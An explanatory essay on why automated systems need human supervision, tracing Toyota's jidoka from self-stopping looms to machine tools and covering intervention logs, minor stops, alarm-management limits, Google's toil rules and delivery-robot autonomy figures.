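# Does an automated system that needs human supervision have a maintenance or work-design problem?

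## Why a machine that needs watching is treated as a warning sign

Many automated systems run with a person beside them to clear jams, watch for faults or approve the next step. Supervision here means any work a person does to keep an automated system running acceptably while it operates. Production engineers at Toyota came to see the need for supervision as a sign that the machine, or the job around it, was unfinished. The idea predates the company and comes from weaving.

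In 1905 the inventor Sakichi Toyoda's firm introduced a power loom that guarded against broken thread in two ways. The warp threads run lengthwise through a loom while a shuttle carries the weft across them, and if either breaks while the loom keeps running, the cloth is damaged. One device on Toyoda's loom kept the warp at a constant tension so that it broke less often. Two others, one for the warp and one for the weft, stopped the loom when a thread broke or the weft ran out. According to Toyota's *The Birth of Jidoka*, which cites the loom's instruction manual, these stopping devices meant that the machine "did not have to be constantly watched" and that one operator could run several.

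Tension control reduces the time a weaver spends on repairs, while automatic halting removes the need to watch the loom. Suppose a warp thread breaks four times an hour and each repair takes three minutes. Without a halting device, a weaver spends twelve minutes on repairs and the other forty-eight watching, because the next break could come at any moment. Tension control that halves the breaks cuts repairs to six minutes but leaves fifty-four minutes of watching, so the weaver still cannot leave the loom. With a halting device alone, repairs still take twelve minutes, but the weaver is free for the other forty-eight. One weaver could then in principle serve five looms, or ten with both devices. The number would be lower in practice, because the weaver has to walk between looms and two may stop at once.

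Engineers can remove the need for a person to watch a machine by making its faults rarer or by making the machine detect them itself. Making faults rarer is enough on its own only if they become so infrequent, or are so minor, that missing one is acceptable.

Toyoda was not the first to build a loom that stopped itself. The American Northrop loom had an automatic stop for broken warp threads from 1895, and one weaver could look after 24 of them, according to the Getty Images caption *Northrop single-shuttle 'S' loom, 1939*. Historians have also questioned the story of how looms led to cars, though this doesn't affect the engineering. In the usual version, the British firm Platt Brothers paid a million yen for the patent rights to a later Toyoda loom, and Sakichi's son Kiichiro used the money to start his car business. Wada (2004), in *Kiichiro Toyoda and the Birth of the Japanese Automobile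 Industry*, found that only 250,000 yen arrived in 1930, and that the Toyoda companies appear to have shared it among about 6,000 employees.

### From looms to machine tools

Taiichi Ohno, the engineer who did most to build Toyota's production system, began his career at the group's spinning and weaving company, where he saw one worker run up to 20 automatic looms. At the car company, he found one man at each machine tool. Tomo Harada, who spent 35 years at Toyota in engineering, maintenance and manufacturing, said in *Summary Notes from Art Smalley Interview with Mr. Harada* that Ohno thought this strange and inefficient.

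However, an operator could not leave a lathe that had to be fed and switched off by hand. In August 1949, Toyota merged two machining organisations into one plant, where Ohno led the work on how one person might run several machines. Purpose-built automatic machines would have solved the problem but cost too much for a company that made so few vehicles, so his shops converted ordinary machines instead. They fitted cams, shaped plates that push a part or tool forward as they turn, and micro-switches, which shut the machine down when a moving part trips them. Toyota's *Facility Modernization Five-year Plan* credits these simple conversions with a dramatic rise in efficiency.

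In *Manufacturing Innovation*, the business historian Michael Cusumano reports that Toyota had one machine per worker before 1947, two in 1947, three to four from 1949 and five on average in 1963. These figures come mainly from Toyota's side, since Cusumano drew the chronology from Ohno's book, an interview with Ohno and a company history. He writes only that the extra machines "seemed" to raise productivity, and Toyota also reorganised its stocks, inspection and scheduling in the same years.

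Some of the work moved elsewhere. A worker with several machines had no time to sharpen cutting tools, so in November 1951 Toyota introduced central sharpening, and a separate department collected, sharpened and delivered them. Machines per worker therefore overstates the labour saved unless those people are included. Toyota also tried to reduce faults, rather than relying on automatic stops alone. Its *Modernization of Facilities* begins the postwar story with repair, describing how Kiichiro Toyoda, by then president, pressed from 1946 for the restoration of overused machine tools.

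Toyota calls the principle behind the self-stopping machine jidoka, or "autonomation" in English. A machine or a worker detects an abnormality and stops at once, so nobody has to watch normal running. The manufacturing consultant Michel Baudin explains in *Jidoka versus automation* (2011) that the name is a pun. The ordinary Japanese word for automation means roughly "making something move by itself", and Toyota added the sign for a person to the character for "move", which turns it into "work" without changing the sound. Ohno used the same distinction on the shop floor. According to Miller's summary in *Gemba Keiei Chapter 22*, Ohno held that a machine turning out defects is running but not working.

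An "abnormality" is a departure from a defined normal condition of the machine, the product or the work, and someone has to define that condition. Toyota therefore wants people to do a job smoothly by hand, and learn to recognize when it goes wrong, before they build the detection into a machine. The company applies the same principle to manual work. An assembly worker who sees a defect can pull a cord to stop the line, and the andon, a light or board, shows where help is needed.

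In *Gemba Keiei Chapter 16*, Miller recounts Ohno's complaint that managers on the weaving side of the group saw the automatic stop as a way to get more output from people by making them run from one halted machine to the next. Ohno thought they should have asked why the thread broke. In the loom arithmetic above, those managers had eliminated the watching but had not reduced the twelve minutes of repairs.

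### Separate timelines for people and machines

Toyota's production handbook (Toyota, 1973) distinguishes saving labour from saving people. When new equipment takes over nine-tenths of someone's work and leaves a tenth, often for "keeping an eye on the machines", it saves labour, but the company has paid for the equipment and still has to employ the person.

The remaining tenth of the work occupies a person's whole shift if it may fall due at any moment. If it came in one block, the person could spend the rest of the day on something else. The handbook illustrates the difference with three operators, each of whom loads a machine and then stands idle while it runs. One operator can do the work of all three by loading and starting each machine in turn, then returning to the first as it finishes, which frees the other two.

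Baudin (2016), in *Separating Human Work From Machine Work [Infographic]*, describes the aim as giving people and machines different timelines. They share one timeline if an operator must be present from start to finish, but if the operator can start a cycle and trust it to complete, their timelines meet only at the beginning and the end. With a washing machine, for example, the owner loads it, presses the button and comes back an hour later. An office printer should work the same way, but in Baudin's example of printing 25 double-sided copies of a 50-page handout, it jams or runs out of paper as soon as its user turns away. A user with the printer beside the desk can get a little work done between stoppages, while one whose printer is in another room stands in front of it the whole time.

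The printer already stops when it jams, so it has the equivalent of the halting device but not of the tension control. Baudin draws two separate tasks from such examples. Engineers have to improve the process until a person can leave the machine for a full cycle. Then someone has to arrange the machines and the work so that the person has something useful to do during that time. If a factory does only the first, people can still be left idle.

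### Tending, monitoring and approving

The printer's user is tending a machine, which means clearing stops, refilling it and restarting it when it clearly needs help. The weaver at a loom with no halting device is monitoring, which means watching a running system for failures that it doesn't signal. Monitoring takes time even when nothing happens, while tending takes time only when something does. Unpredictable stops can still restrict a person almost as much as monitoring, as the example of the printer in the other room shows.

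The remaining kind of supervision is approving, which means giving or refusing permission before a system takes a step. For example, an engineer may have to confirm each change that a software tool proposes. There are few examples among looms and lathes, but Toyota met something close to approving when it decided in 2007 to extend jidoka to all its departments, including offices. *Applying the Jidoka concept to white-collar departments* (Manabe, Heller and Marinov, 2026) describes the method. Staff break a process into single decisions and write down what information each one needs before it can start and what criteria its output must meet before it goes to the next person. The employee who does the work, rather than a supervisor or inspector, then judges it against those criteria.

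This suggests that building the test into the step can sometimes remove the need for a person to approve the work, just as the loom removed the need for monitoring. Manabe and colleagues add that the criteria are not easy to settle. Their evidence that the method is worthwhile is fairly weak, since it comes largely from interviews with managers whose job was to promote it.

### Four reasons why someone is watching

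A visitor who sees a person standing at a running machine cannot tell why the person is there just by looking. At least four conditions could explain it, and they call for different responses.

If a system needs supervision because it stops often, the problem is one of engineering and maintenance. In the 1920s, Kiichiro Toyoda's team developed a mechanism that changed a loom's shuttle automatically. They tested 30 looms until they were sure they had removed every problem, then fitted the mechanism to 200 new ordinary looms. In an account quoted by Wada, Kiichiro called the result "a disaster", with breakdowns that no adjustment seemed to cure. The ordinary looms were too imprecise for the new part, so the team eventually designed a complete loom around it. More attendants could have kept the 200 looms running, though poorly, but they would have been covering for a fault in the design.

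Or the system may fail silently, meaning that it keeps running without detecting or reporting the failure. Harada gave Smalley examples from machining that an untrained eye would miss, including the concentration of the quenching fluid in a hardening process and the preload on a lathe's spindle bearings. If one of these drifts, the machine can keep running at full speed while the parts go bad. Even a very rare silent failure may occupy one person full time, because someone has to watch continuously whether it happens hourly or once a year. A sensor and an automatic stop help more here than better maintenance.

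Sometimes the operator could safely leave the machine but is required to stay anyway, as with the three idle operators in the 1973 handbook. Perhaps the machines stand too far apart, or the factory has always put one person on each, or nobody has planned other work for the minutes in between. In *What does "separating human work from machine work" mean?*, Ballé (2016) proposes questions for finding such cases, such as whether people have to stand by after pressing the start button to make sure the cycle runs properly. Ballé would ask the same questions in offices, where staff "babysit" a request through a system because they know that otherwise no answer will come. If nothing would go wrong in the person's absence, the fault is in the design of the work, and repairing the machine will not fix it.

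The hardest cases are systems that meet situations nobody could specify beforehand, or whose failures would be serious enough to justify a second check. In these cases, human supervision may be a sensible part of the design. An automatic stop compares what is happening with a definition of normal, so engineers cannot build one where they cannot write that definition. Baudin, an advocate of jidoka, accepts that even a fully automatic plant needs people to monitor its operations and respond to emergencies. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Bainbridge cited electric power networks as highly automated systems that still need human supervision.

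An operator may be needed for several of these reasons at once. Someone who clears jams all morning may also be the only person who would notice a silent failure. A manager who fixes the jams and removes the operator will lose both the ability to clear any further jams and the check for silent failures.

### A strong claim and a weak one

In its strong form, the Toyota view is that all supervision is a defect, and that a properly finished machine in a properly designed job would need none. The 1973 handbook leans this way. It lists standing and watching as unnecessary activity and says that a person assigned to guard a machine adds no value. But jidoka still relies on someone coming when the andon lights up, and answering that call is tending. Toyota set out to abolish monitoring but kept tending, and wanted its engineers to treat each stop as a fault to trace. The strong claim is therefore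 better as a goal than as a description of any factory, including Toyota's.

The weak claim is that the need for supervision is a symptom that someone should investigate. The investigation may lead to a repair, a sensor, a different job, or a decision to leave the watcher in place.

Evidence from factories, vehicle fleets and AI systems can test both the strong and the weak claim. The strong claim is false if some reliable systems, with good detection and sensible jobs around them, produce worse results without a human supervisor. The weak claim is harder to refute, because people who traced the causes of supervision would have to repeatedly find nothing they could usefully change, so that they could learn nothing about the machine or the job from the presence of a supervisor.

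## How to record what the person watching does

Before anyone can say why a machine needs supervision, they need a record of what the supervision consists of. The simplest is a log of every intervention over a fixed period, with a separate tally of the time a person spends only watching. Each entry gives the time, the trigger, whether the machine signalled the problem or the person found it, what the person did, and how long it took. An invented half-hour at a carton-packing machine might look like this:

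| Time | Trigger | Who noticed first | Action | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:04 | Carton jammed in feeder | Machine (stopped, light on) | Pulled carton out, restarted | 1 min |
| 09:11 | Labels drifting off centre | Person | Moved the guide while the machine ran | 2 min |
| 09:19 | Glue empty | Machine (stopped, light on) | Refilled, restarted | 3 min |
| 09:26 | Carton jammed in feeder | Machine (stopped, light on) | Pulled carton out, restarted | 1 min |
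| Rest of the half-hour | None | – | Watching only | 23 min |

The machine ran for 25 minutes and stood still for five, with four interventions, so its mean time between assists, the average time it ran before a person had to step in, was 6.25 minutes. A counter wired to the machine would have recorded only the three stops and given a figure of 8.3 minutes, because the machine kept running when the labels drifted. Correcting the drift was also the only intervention that came from monitoring rather than tending. Without the operator, the machine would have kept putting labels in the wrong place.

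The duration should run from the trigger until the machine is working normally again. A jam that takes 20 seconds to clear can stop output for six minutes if the operator is at the far end of the line, so it also helps to note when the operator arrived. If the person's job is approving steps, each request is an entry, and the person's answer, including any changes they made, is the action.

People don't log the time they spend only watching, so it has to be measured another way. If the person has no other duties, as in the table, watching time is the length of the shift minus the time spent intervening. Otherwise, an observer can check at random moments whether the person is intervening, watching or doing something else. About 400 checks are enough to estimate each activity's share of the time to within five percentage points. The observer should also ask what the person is watching for,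 because the answer "the labels" calls for a different remedy than "nothing, but I have to be here."

### How long to keep the log

How long to record depends more on the number of interventions than on the number of days. If stops come at random, a hundred of them give an average accurate to roughly 10%. A machine that needs help every two and a half minutes reaches a hundred stops in a little over four hours of running, while one that needs help every 167 minutes takes nearly 280 hours. The recording period should also cover different shifts, products and changeovers.

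Forty hours without an intervention sets only a lower limit on the mean time between assists, which is about 13 hours at 95% confidence, or a third of the time observed. Silent failures are even harder to catch this way. A failure that happens once a year has about a 4% chance of appearing in a two-week log. If the log has no problems that a person noticed first, that is only weak evidence that the watching is useless, and whoever reads the log should also check customer complaints, scrap records and past accidents.

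### Why hand-kept records miss short stops

Most factories already keep some record of stoppages, but it usually leaves out most minor stops, which are short interruptions that an operator clears without calling maintenance.

Operators who record stops by hand tend to write down the long ones and skip the short ones, partly because recording them all takes so much time. Suppose a machine runs for two and a half minutes between stops and each stop takes 30 seconds to clear. That makes 160 stops in an eight-hour shift, and at 20 seconds an entry the operator would spend 53 minutes writing. ST-One (2025), a vendor of factory monitoring systems, describes a drinks plant where employees collected the data by hand every hour and typed it up at the end of the day. Someone had to remember a 30-second jam at ten past the hour for 50 minutes before recording it. *Food & Beverage Manufacturing*, an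 article by another vendor, TeepTrak, claims that most plants don't track such stops because they are too short for operators to log. Both companies sell alternatives to hand records, so they may overstate how bad those records are, but the arithmetic also suggests that operators would miss many short stops.

The entries that operators do make can also be hard to use. Bengtsson, Andersson and Ekström (2022), in *Measuring preconceived beliefs on the results of overall equipment effectiveness*, cite earlier research by Hedman and colleagues on 884 machines at 23 companies, where much of the lost time was in entries that nobody had classified. They ran their own study at a vehicle-component plant where operators logged losses by hand on 50 machines. They showed managers pairs of causes and asked which had cost more hours. The managers did reasonably well overall, but they thought that lack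 of material came up far more often than the log showed. The plant discussed its figures every week, so managers elsewhere may do worse. However, the survey could only compare the managers' beliefs with the operators' log, which may have left out some stops.

A practical compromise is to have the machine's controller record when it stops and starts, and ask the person to note only the trigger and what they did. For stops that happen too fast to follow, someone has to wait by the machine or leave a camera running until one occurs. The controller cannot record the person watching the machine or catching problems while it runs, so a human observer still has to record those.

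### How much minor stops cost

The usual figures for minor stops come from total productive maintenance, a Japanese programme in which operators do part of the upkeep of their own machines. According to a guide on leanmanufacturing.online, minor stops make up 20–40% of all losses on automatic assembly machines and similar equipment, tied with changeovers as the largest loss. For high-speed machines, the guide recommends counting the machine cycles between stops. It gives 100–200 cycles as common before improvement and more than 10,000 after.

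These are a practitioner's figures, and the guide gives no data for them. For *Micro downtime*, Zennaro, Battini, Sgarbossa and colleagues (2018) collected times to failure and times to repair at the Italian bottler San Benedetto. Stops of under 15 minutes accounted for 57% of the inefficiency. That is well above the guide's range, but the two numbers are not directly comparable, because the researchers had picked the least efficient line for closer study and 15 minutes is a long limit for a minor stop. The drinks plant in ST-One's account used a limit of ten minutes. Any quoted share for minor stops should therefore include the cut-off.

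The San Benedetto study supports the claim that short stops can cause very large losses, but gives less support to the fiftyfold improvement. The most attractive single investment the researchers found would have recovered 1.44% of overall equipment effectiveness, a standard score calculated by multiplying a machine's availability, speed and share of good output. A factory might still get from 150 cycles to 10,000 by making many such changes, but the study does not show one doing so.

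Measuring lost output can also hide how much attention a machine needs. If a machine stops every two and a half minutes and an operator restarts it within five seconds, it loses only about 3% of its time. A manager would conclude from that figure that the machine is healthy, even though the operator can never leave it.

### How long a machine can run alone

The mean time between assists gives a direct estimate of what happens when the operator walks away. Call it M, and suppose that stops come at random, so that a machine is as likely to stop in one minute of running as in any other. The chance of getting through a short interval of length d is then about 1 − d/M. Multiplying these chances together over a longer period T gives

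chance of running for T without a stop = exp(−T/M).

If nobody is there to restart the machine, its first stop ends production for the rest of the period. Adding up the chance that it is still running at each moment from 0 to T gives

expected running time before the first stop = M(1 − exp(−T/M)).

For a machine that makes 60 cycles a minute, the results are as follows.

| Cycles between stops | M | Chance of a one-hour break without a stop | Expected running in that hour | Chance of an eight-hour night without a stop | Expected running in that night |
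|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 2.5 min | Practically nil | 2.5 min | Practically nil | 2.5 min |
| 10,000 | 167 min | 70% | 50 min | 6% | 157 min |
| 100,000 | 1,667 min | 96% | 59 min | 75% | 417 min |

At 150 cycles between stops, an unattended lunch hour and an unattended night yield the same two and a half minutes of work. This is why, according to the guide on leanmanufacturing.online, running a line through breaks achieves little while minor stops are frequent, even if the line never breaks down and makes no defects. At 10,000 cycles, running through the lunch hour is worthwhile, but the machine still stands idle for about two-thirds of the night. To have a 90% chance of a whole night without a stop, the factory would need about 273,000 cycles between stops, or 27 times the guide's figure for an improved machine.

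The assumption that stops are random is often wrong enough to matter. Stops may bunch together after a changeover or when a poor batch of material arrives. A machine left alone just after a changeover is then more likely to stop than the formula predicts, and one left an hour later may be less likely to. Stops caused by wear are not random either. A cutting tool that lasts six hours will end an eight-hour run, however rare other stops are. Zennaro and colleagues fitted probability distributions to their bottling data for this kind of reason, rather than relying on averages. A simpler check is to take many times in the log when an operator might really have left, and count how often the machine then ran for an hour without help. The count is more reliable than the formula if the two differ widely.

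The formula also assumes that every problem stops the machine. If the labels drift at 09:11 and nobody is there, the machine may keep running and produce eight hours of scrap.

### A flattering figure from Seoul

Operators of robots and vehicles often report the share of time or distance covered without help, which can mislead in the same way as the 3% of lost time. *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone* (Rojas, December 2026) describes the sidewalk robots of Baemin, a South Korean food-delivery platform. The full headline adds that remote staff "steer it through every crosswalk, jam and stuck wheel". Rojas took the number from *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* (Lee, 2026), whose headline gives nearly the opposite impression. Lee's article reports an announcement by Woowa Brothers, which runs Baemin, so the figure comes from the company,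 not from a study. It is also a share of distance, although Lee's headline calls it a share of journeys.

Lee does not give the number of interventions per trip or per hour, and it cannot be calculated from the published share. The robots drive themselves more than 7,000 kilometres a month. If that is 99.2% of the total, people control them for about 56 kilometres. If an average round trip is three kilometres, which is plausible for a service with a radius of about two and a half, the robots make about 2,350 trips a month, with an average of 24 metres under human control on each.

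Those 24 metres could be two 12-metre crossings, one each way, in which case an operator helps with every delivery. Or one trip in ten could need a 240-metre rescue, while the other nine need no help. The service runs for 14 hours a day, so the crossings would mean about 11 interventions an hour across the fleet, and the rescues about one every two hours. The 99.2% figure is consistent with both patterns, and would be consistent with either headline. Help that doesn't move the robot, such as confirming that a path is clear, would not affect the figure.

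Lee does report that interventions per delivery have fallen to about one-eighth of their initial level. This is a better kind of measure, but without the starting point it could mean a fall from eight per delivery to one, or from 0.8 to 0.1. Rojas also reports a claim by the American operator Serve Robotics that new software cut supervisors' interventions by a third, but this too lacks a starting point.

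Any such count depends on whose work the company includes. For *Is Robot Labor Labor?*, Cheon and Shin (2026) spent more than 120 hours following delivery robots and interviewing people in two Seoul districts. Field staff in ordinary clothes carried controllers and walked behind robots that seemed to be on their own, stepping in when something went wrong. In the mornings, these workers drove the robots to their waiting places by hand. Shop employees loaded the food, answered alerts and split large orders between several robots. Cheon and Shin do not name the companies, so their findings may not apply to Baemin. But a log kept only in a remote control room would have missed nearly all of this work, which is a reason to record what everyone near the machine does, whatever their job title.

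Woowa Brothers also changed how its operators work. At launch, one person watched two or three robots continuously. Now the system gives an operator a task only when a robot needs help, and one person covers more than 20. The company has replaced monitoring with tending, much as the self-stopping loom did. This makes the fall in interventions harder to interpret. An operator who waits for a call will not step in before a robot gets into trouble, or when it does something wrong without reporting it, as someone watching continuously sometimes would. Some of the fall may therefore come from better driving and some from problems that nobody now sees. To tell them apart, the company would need to know how many early interventions began with a person noticing something that the robot had not reported.

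## How to trace repeated interventions to their causes

An intervention log shows which problems keep coming back. Finding out why takes some experiments, because the same jam can come from a dirty belt, a weak design or a gap in what the operator knows. Someone should take the recurring triggers one at a time, starting with those that cost the most time, and put each through three tests in this order:

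1. Clean the equipment and restore it to its design condition. If the intervention is no longer needed, the cause was poor maintenance.
2. If people still have to intervene on well-kept equipment, look for a fault in the design of the machine or the process, including the material that goes into it.
3. Ask whether the intervention would disappear if the person nearest the machine knew how to deal with the cause, or had permission to. If so, the fault is in the design of the work.

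Any interventions that remain may require lasting supervision. An intervention can have more than one cause, so the third test is worth running even when the first has explained the fault.

### The yoghurt trays

Müller and Oehm (2019), in *Process industries versus discrete processing*, describe a case with overlapping causes. In a yoghurt-packing plant, paperboard trays full of cups start falling off a conveyor belt. Operators stop the machines, remove the trays, clean up and restart. Seven minutes later more trays fall, and the fault keeps returning without anyone knowing why. At the shift handover, an incoming operator hears about the problem, recognises it and wipes the belt with a wet sponge. No trays fall during that shift.

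A later analysis traces the problem to paperboard dust, which has worn off the trays and collected on the belt, reducing its grip. At one point the conveyor has to turn each tray through 90 degrees. With too little friction, it turns the tray only about 85 degrees, so the tray tilts and drops off in the next section.

If trays fell after every seven minutes of running and each clean-up took three minutes, an eight-hour shift would have 48 stops and lose 2.4 hours. These figures are assumed. Müller and Oehm present the case as an illustrative scenario, without measurements, and acknowledge that much of what they report about such plants comes from informal observation and conversations with experts. The case illustrates well how to diagnose a fault, but it isn't evidence of how often a fix as simple as a sponge will be enough.

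### Restoring the design condition

A machine is in its design condition when its surfaces are clean, its parts are unworn and correctly aligned, its sensors work and its settings match the specification. If nobody has written these conditions down, someone has to do that first.

The yoghurt operators cleaned up the mess after each stop but didn't clean the surface on which the trays turn. They could easily have concluded that cleaning doesn't help.

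The rarer the fault used to be, the longer the machine must run without it to show that the fix worked. If stops come at random, the formula for unattended running gives an unimproved machine about a 5% chance of running for three times its average interval without a stop. A machine that used to stop every seven minutes must therefore run for about 21 minutes without stopping before anyone can credit the cleaning, while one that stopped every 40 hours must run for 120 hours. A whole shift without a fallen tray is far too long to be luck. But something else, such as the batch of trays, could also have changed at the handover, so the later analysis of the dust was worth doing.

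The time a fault takes to return also helps distinguish a maintenance problem from a design problem. If trays start to fall again two days after the belt is wiped, the plant should wipe it daily. If they fall again after 40 minutes, the wiping has become a form of tending, and the plant should consider changing the design.

Restoration comes first partly because it is usually cheap. Engineers who skip it also risk changing a design to compensate for dirt. Someone who watched the trays fall might have fitted a rail to push each one through the last five degrees. The rail might have worked, but the dust would still have been on the belt, where it could cause trouble elsewhere.

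### Faults that persist on well-kept equipment

If a fault returns immediately on a machine in good condition, more maintenance is unlikely to help. Kiichiro Toyoda's team found this when it fitted an automatic shuttle changer to 200 ordinary looms.

A new machine may never have worked as its designers intended, in which case maintenance has no earlier working condition to restore. Müller and Oehm cite research on dairy packaging machines early in their life, which ran for an average of 4.5 minutes between faults. In a juice-bottling plant in the middle of its life, the average was 748 minutes. The plants and products differ, so age may explain only part of this gap, but judging the maintenance crew on a new line by the standards of an established one would be a mistake.

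In the yoghurt case, wiping the belt removes the dust, but the trays keep shedding more. The plant could change the design by trying a tray that sheds less or a turning device that doesn't depend on friction. Whether either is worth the money depends on how often the belt needs wiping.

Müller and Oehm argue that no designer could have anticipated the need for a sensor that detects dust on a conveyor belt. Engineers can still add sensors once they know how the dust causes the fault. For example, a sensor could check the angle of each tray and stop the belt when one turns only 85 degrees. The operators would no longer have to clear up spilled yoghurt, but they would still have to come every few minutes until someone wiped the belt.

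A bad batch of material can stop a sound machine, and it is easy to blame maintenance for the stops. Müller and Oehm explain that moisture makes paperboard easier to form but also weaker, so it may fracture, and that plants leave many such influences unmeasured. A mechanic may respond by replacing good parts. If the next batch happens to be drier, people will probably think the new parts fixed the problem.

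A better test is to run two batches on the same machine on the same day, and then run the suspect batch on another machine. If the stops follow the batch, the machine is probably not worn. The plant should complain to the supplier if the batch is outside its specification. If the batch meets its specification, the machine tolerates too little variation, which is a design fault.

### What the nearest person knows and may do

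For the third test, it helps to split the log by operator and by shift. A machine running the same product should need roughly the same number of interventions whoever is beside it. If one person intervenes far less often, and this holds over several shifts, that person may know something the others don't. (It is also possible that they are letting faults through, so the quality of the output needs a check as well.)

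The dirty belt in the yoghurt plant was a maintenance fault, but it stayed dirty because the operators on duty did not know, as their colleague did, that dust made the trays fall. Wiping the belt once would have solved the problem only until dust built up again on a shift without that colleague, and if the plant had just told everyone about the dust, someone would still have had to remember to wipe it. Putting the belt on the regular cleaning list, with the reason written beside it, deals with both problems.

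Sometimes the operator knows how to fix the problem but isn't allowed to. A rule may reserve adjustments for maintenance staff, or a supervisor may object to stopping the belt for a minute. The plant can test whether the restriction is causing the repeated interventions by lifting it for a few weeks and comparing the logs. Researchers have run similar experiments on operator authority.

Other interventions involve no fault, but their timing still keeps a person at the machine. The log of the carton-packing machine shows that the glue ran out, which happens even on a well-maintained machine. An operator who knows that a tank lasts three hours can top it up at every break, so the machine won't stop unexpectedly for glue. A larger tank would achieve much the same by changing the machine instead of the job.

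Müller and Oehm's other scenario comes closer to work that passes all three tests. A pump in a chemical plant makes an unusual noise, and operators suspect cavitation, in which gas bubbles form where the pressure in a liquid drops too low, then implode against the pump. They could raise the level in the reactor that feeds the pump, slow the pump down, or change the mix of liquids flowing in. Raising the level is possible only if the reactor isn't too full, slowing the pump reduces output, and changing the mix may ruin the product. The best choice depends on what the plant is making and how urgently the customer wants it.

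With cleaner equipment, the operators would still have to make that choice, and they already have the knowledge and permission to act. But if the noise came back every week, the plant should return to the second test and ask why the pump so often runs close to its limit.

### Alarms as a record of upkeep

Control-room operators in refineries and chemical plants cannot see most of the process, so they rely on instrument readings and alarms. The control system stores the time and source of each alarm, which gives these plants much of an intervention log, but the log usually omits the operator's response.

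Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, advises in *Why is alarm management an issue?* that every alarm should be relevant to the operator and have a defined response. Many alarms don't meet this standard. A nuisance alarm is one that operators have come to expect and mostly ignore. A standing alarm stays on because the condition behind it persists, and after about 24 hours engineers call it stale. A chattering alarm switches on and off repeatedly, often three or more times in a minute.

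The usual limits come from EEMUA 191, a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, and ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation. The limits below are taken from the IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), which collects them. The possible causes come from the same guidance and from *Alarm Management By the Numbers*, an article by VanCamp, a marketing manager at the control-system maker Emerson who also sat on the ISA-18.2 committee.

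| Measure | Recommended limit | Possible causes of a worse figure |
|---|---|---|
| New alarms per operator in normal running | About 1 in ten minutes | Recurring faults, or messages that need no action |
| New alarms in the worst ten minutes | 10 | Several alarms for one event |
| Alarms on for more than 24 hours | Fewer than 5 (ISA-18.2) or 10 (EEMUA 191) | Overdue repairs, idle equipment, outdated settings |
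| Chattering alarms, and others that come on only briefly | None | Faulty hardware, missing filters |
| Share of alarms from the ten most frequent sources | 5% | A few nuisance alarms |

The limit of one alarm in ten minutes gives an operator time to assess a problem, act on it and see the process respond. VanCamp says a person can manage at most 12 alarms an hour, or two in ten minutes, over the long term. These numbers come largely from the experience of the companies on the committees, and VanCamp acknowledges that they need more research. The EEMUA limits come from the 2013 edition of the guide, which *Alarm Systems* (2024) has replaced.

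Plants have found the limits hard to meet. Honeywell (2005) surveyed 37 operator consoles and found that alarm rates in normal operation were within the recommended limit at about a third of them and within the manageable limit at another quarter. Only two consoles came close to meeting the limit of ten alarms in the first ten minutes after a major upset.

The total alarm rate measures how busy the operator is, but counting alarms by source is more useful for finding their causes. VanCamp reports that in many control systems, as few as ten sources out of many thousands produce about 80% of the alarms. In one example, a single source produced 15%. An engineer who applies the three tests to ten sources may therefore deal with most of the load.

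The tests are still necessary because an alarm can chatter from either a design fault or a faulty sensor. Suppose an alarm sounds when a tank is 80% full, and ripples move the surface between 79% and 81%. The alarm will keep switching on and off even though the tank and sensor work properly. Engineers can fix this design fault with a deadband, which keeps the alarm on until the level drops to, say, 77%. But if the surface is still and the reading jumps about, the sensor needs repair.

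Stale alarms are often a more direct record of neglect. Some stay on after the operator has done everything possible, because the equipment needs maintenance. VanCamp thinks this probably misuses the alarm system as a list of outstanding repairs, but the list is useful for tracing causes. The third test applies to alarms too, because if the operator cannot name the right response, either the alarm has no purpose or nobody has explained it.

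Some plants have had both poor alarms and poor maintenance. On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires struck the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales after staff had faced a barrage of alarms for five hours. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists inadequate maintenance of the plant and its instruments among the failings. It also lists design faults. The company had modified the plant without assessing the consequences, and the control-room displays gave no proper overview of the process. Too many alarms made the operators' response less effective, and there were attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down.

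One control valve was closed while the control system showed it as open. Adding operators at the same screens would not have revealed the fault, because they would have seen the same false reading. HSE found so many failings that no one can tell from the accident how much harm poor maintenance alone would have done. The accident still suggests that a plant with too many alarms should check its equipment and displays before adding people to answer the alarms.

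### Google's limits on manual work and pages

People also intervene in software systems by restarting them, running scripts by hand and answering alerts. At Google, site reliability engineers do this for services such as Search and Gmail. Google's *Eliminating Toil* opens with a rule from one of these engineers, Carla Geisser, that a system has a bug if a person needs to touch it during normal operation. This is close to the strong form of the Toyota view. Geisser adds that the definition of normal changes as systems grow. If each server needs a repair once a month, the work is a small chore with ten servers, but ten thousand servers need about 14 repairs an hour.

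Google calls this kind of work "toil". It is manual and repetitive, a machine could do it, and it tends to grow in proportion to the size of the service. Another sign is that the task leaves the service no better than before. Clearing fallen yoghurt trays is toil by this definition, but finding the dust is not.

The company does not expect to eliminate toil. Its engineers should spend no more than half their time on it, averaged over a few quarters or a year, and use the rest for work that improves the service. In its surveys, engineers reported spending about a third of their time on toil on average, with individual answers ranging from none to 80%. Being on call sets a minimum. If six engineers take turns and each is on call for two weeks in every six, on-call duty alone takes up a third of their time.

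Google's *Being On-Call* sets a separate limit on pages, the urgent alerts that call an engineer to a problem. It allows at most two incidents in a 12-hour shift, and a typical day should have none. The limit is two because an incident takes about six hours on average, including the time to find the root cause, fix the bugs and write a report.

A control-room operator who received one alarm every ten minutes would get 72 in the same 12 hours. The limits differ so much mainly because the alarm guidelines allow time to respond to each problem, while Google also allows time to stop it from recurring. A factory that expects its operators to trace the causes of jams will have to give them time for that too, or they will only clear the jams.

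Google considers a service badly designed if it raises several complicated alerts a day, even when each one needs human judgement, and counts responding to them as toil until someone has rebuilt the service. This makes the three tests stricter, because the need for judgement is a good reason to keep a supervisor only if a better design could not have prevented the situation that requires it.

If another team's changes cause the alerts, the reliability engineers can also ask the service's developers to take over all the on-call work until the service meets the required standard. This rarely happens, but it changes the work design by sending the alerts to the people best placed to fix their cause. Google is describing its own practice and does not compare it with similar teams that lack such limits, so its account is better evidence that a large company can work this way than that the limits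 make services more reliable.

### Treating symptoms and missing silent failures

Operators who spend a shift clearing trays are treating a symptom, and so are operators who suppress a stale alarm. The alarm disappears from the list and the plant's figures improve, but, as VanCamp points out, the underlying condition is still there.

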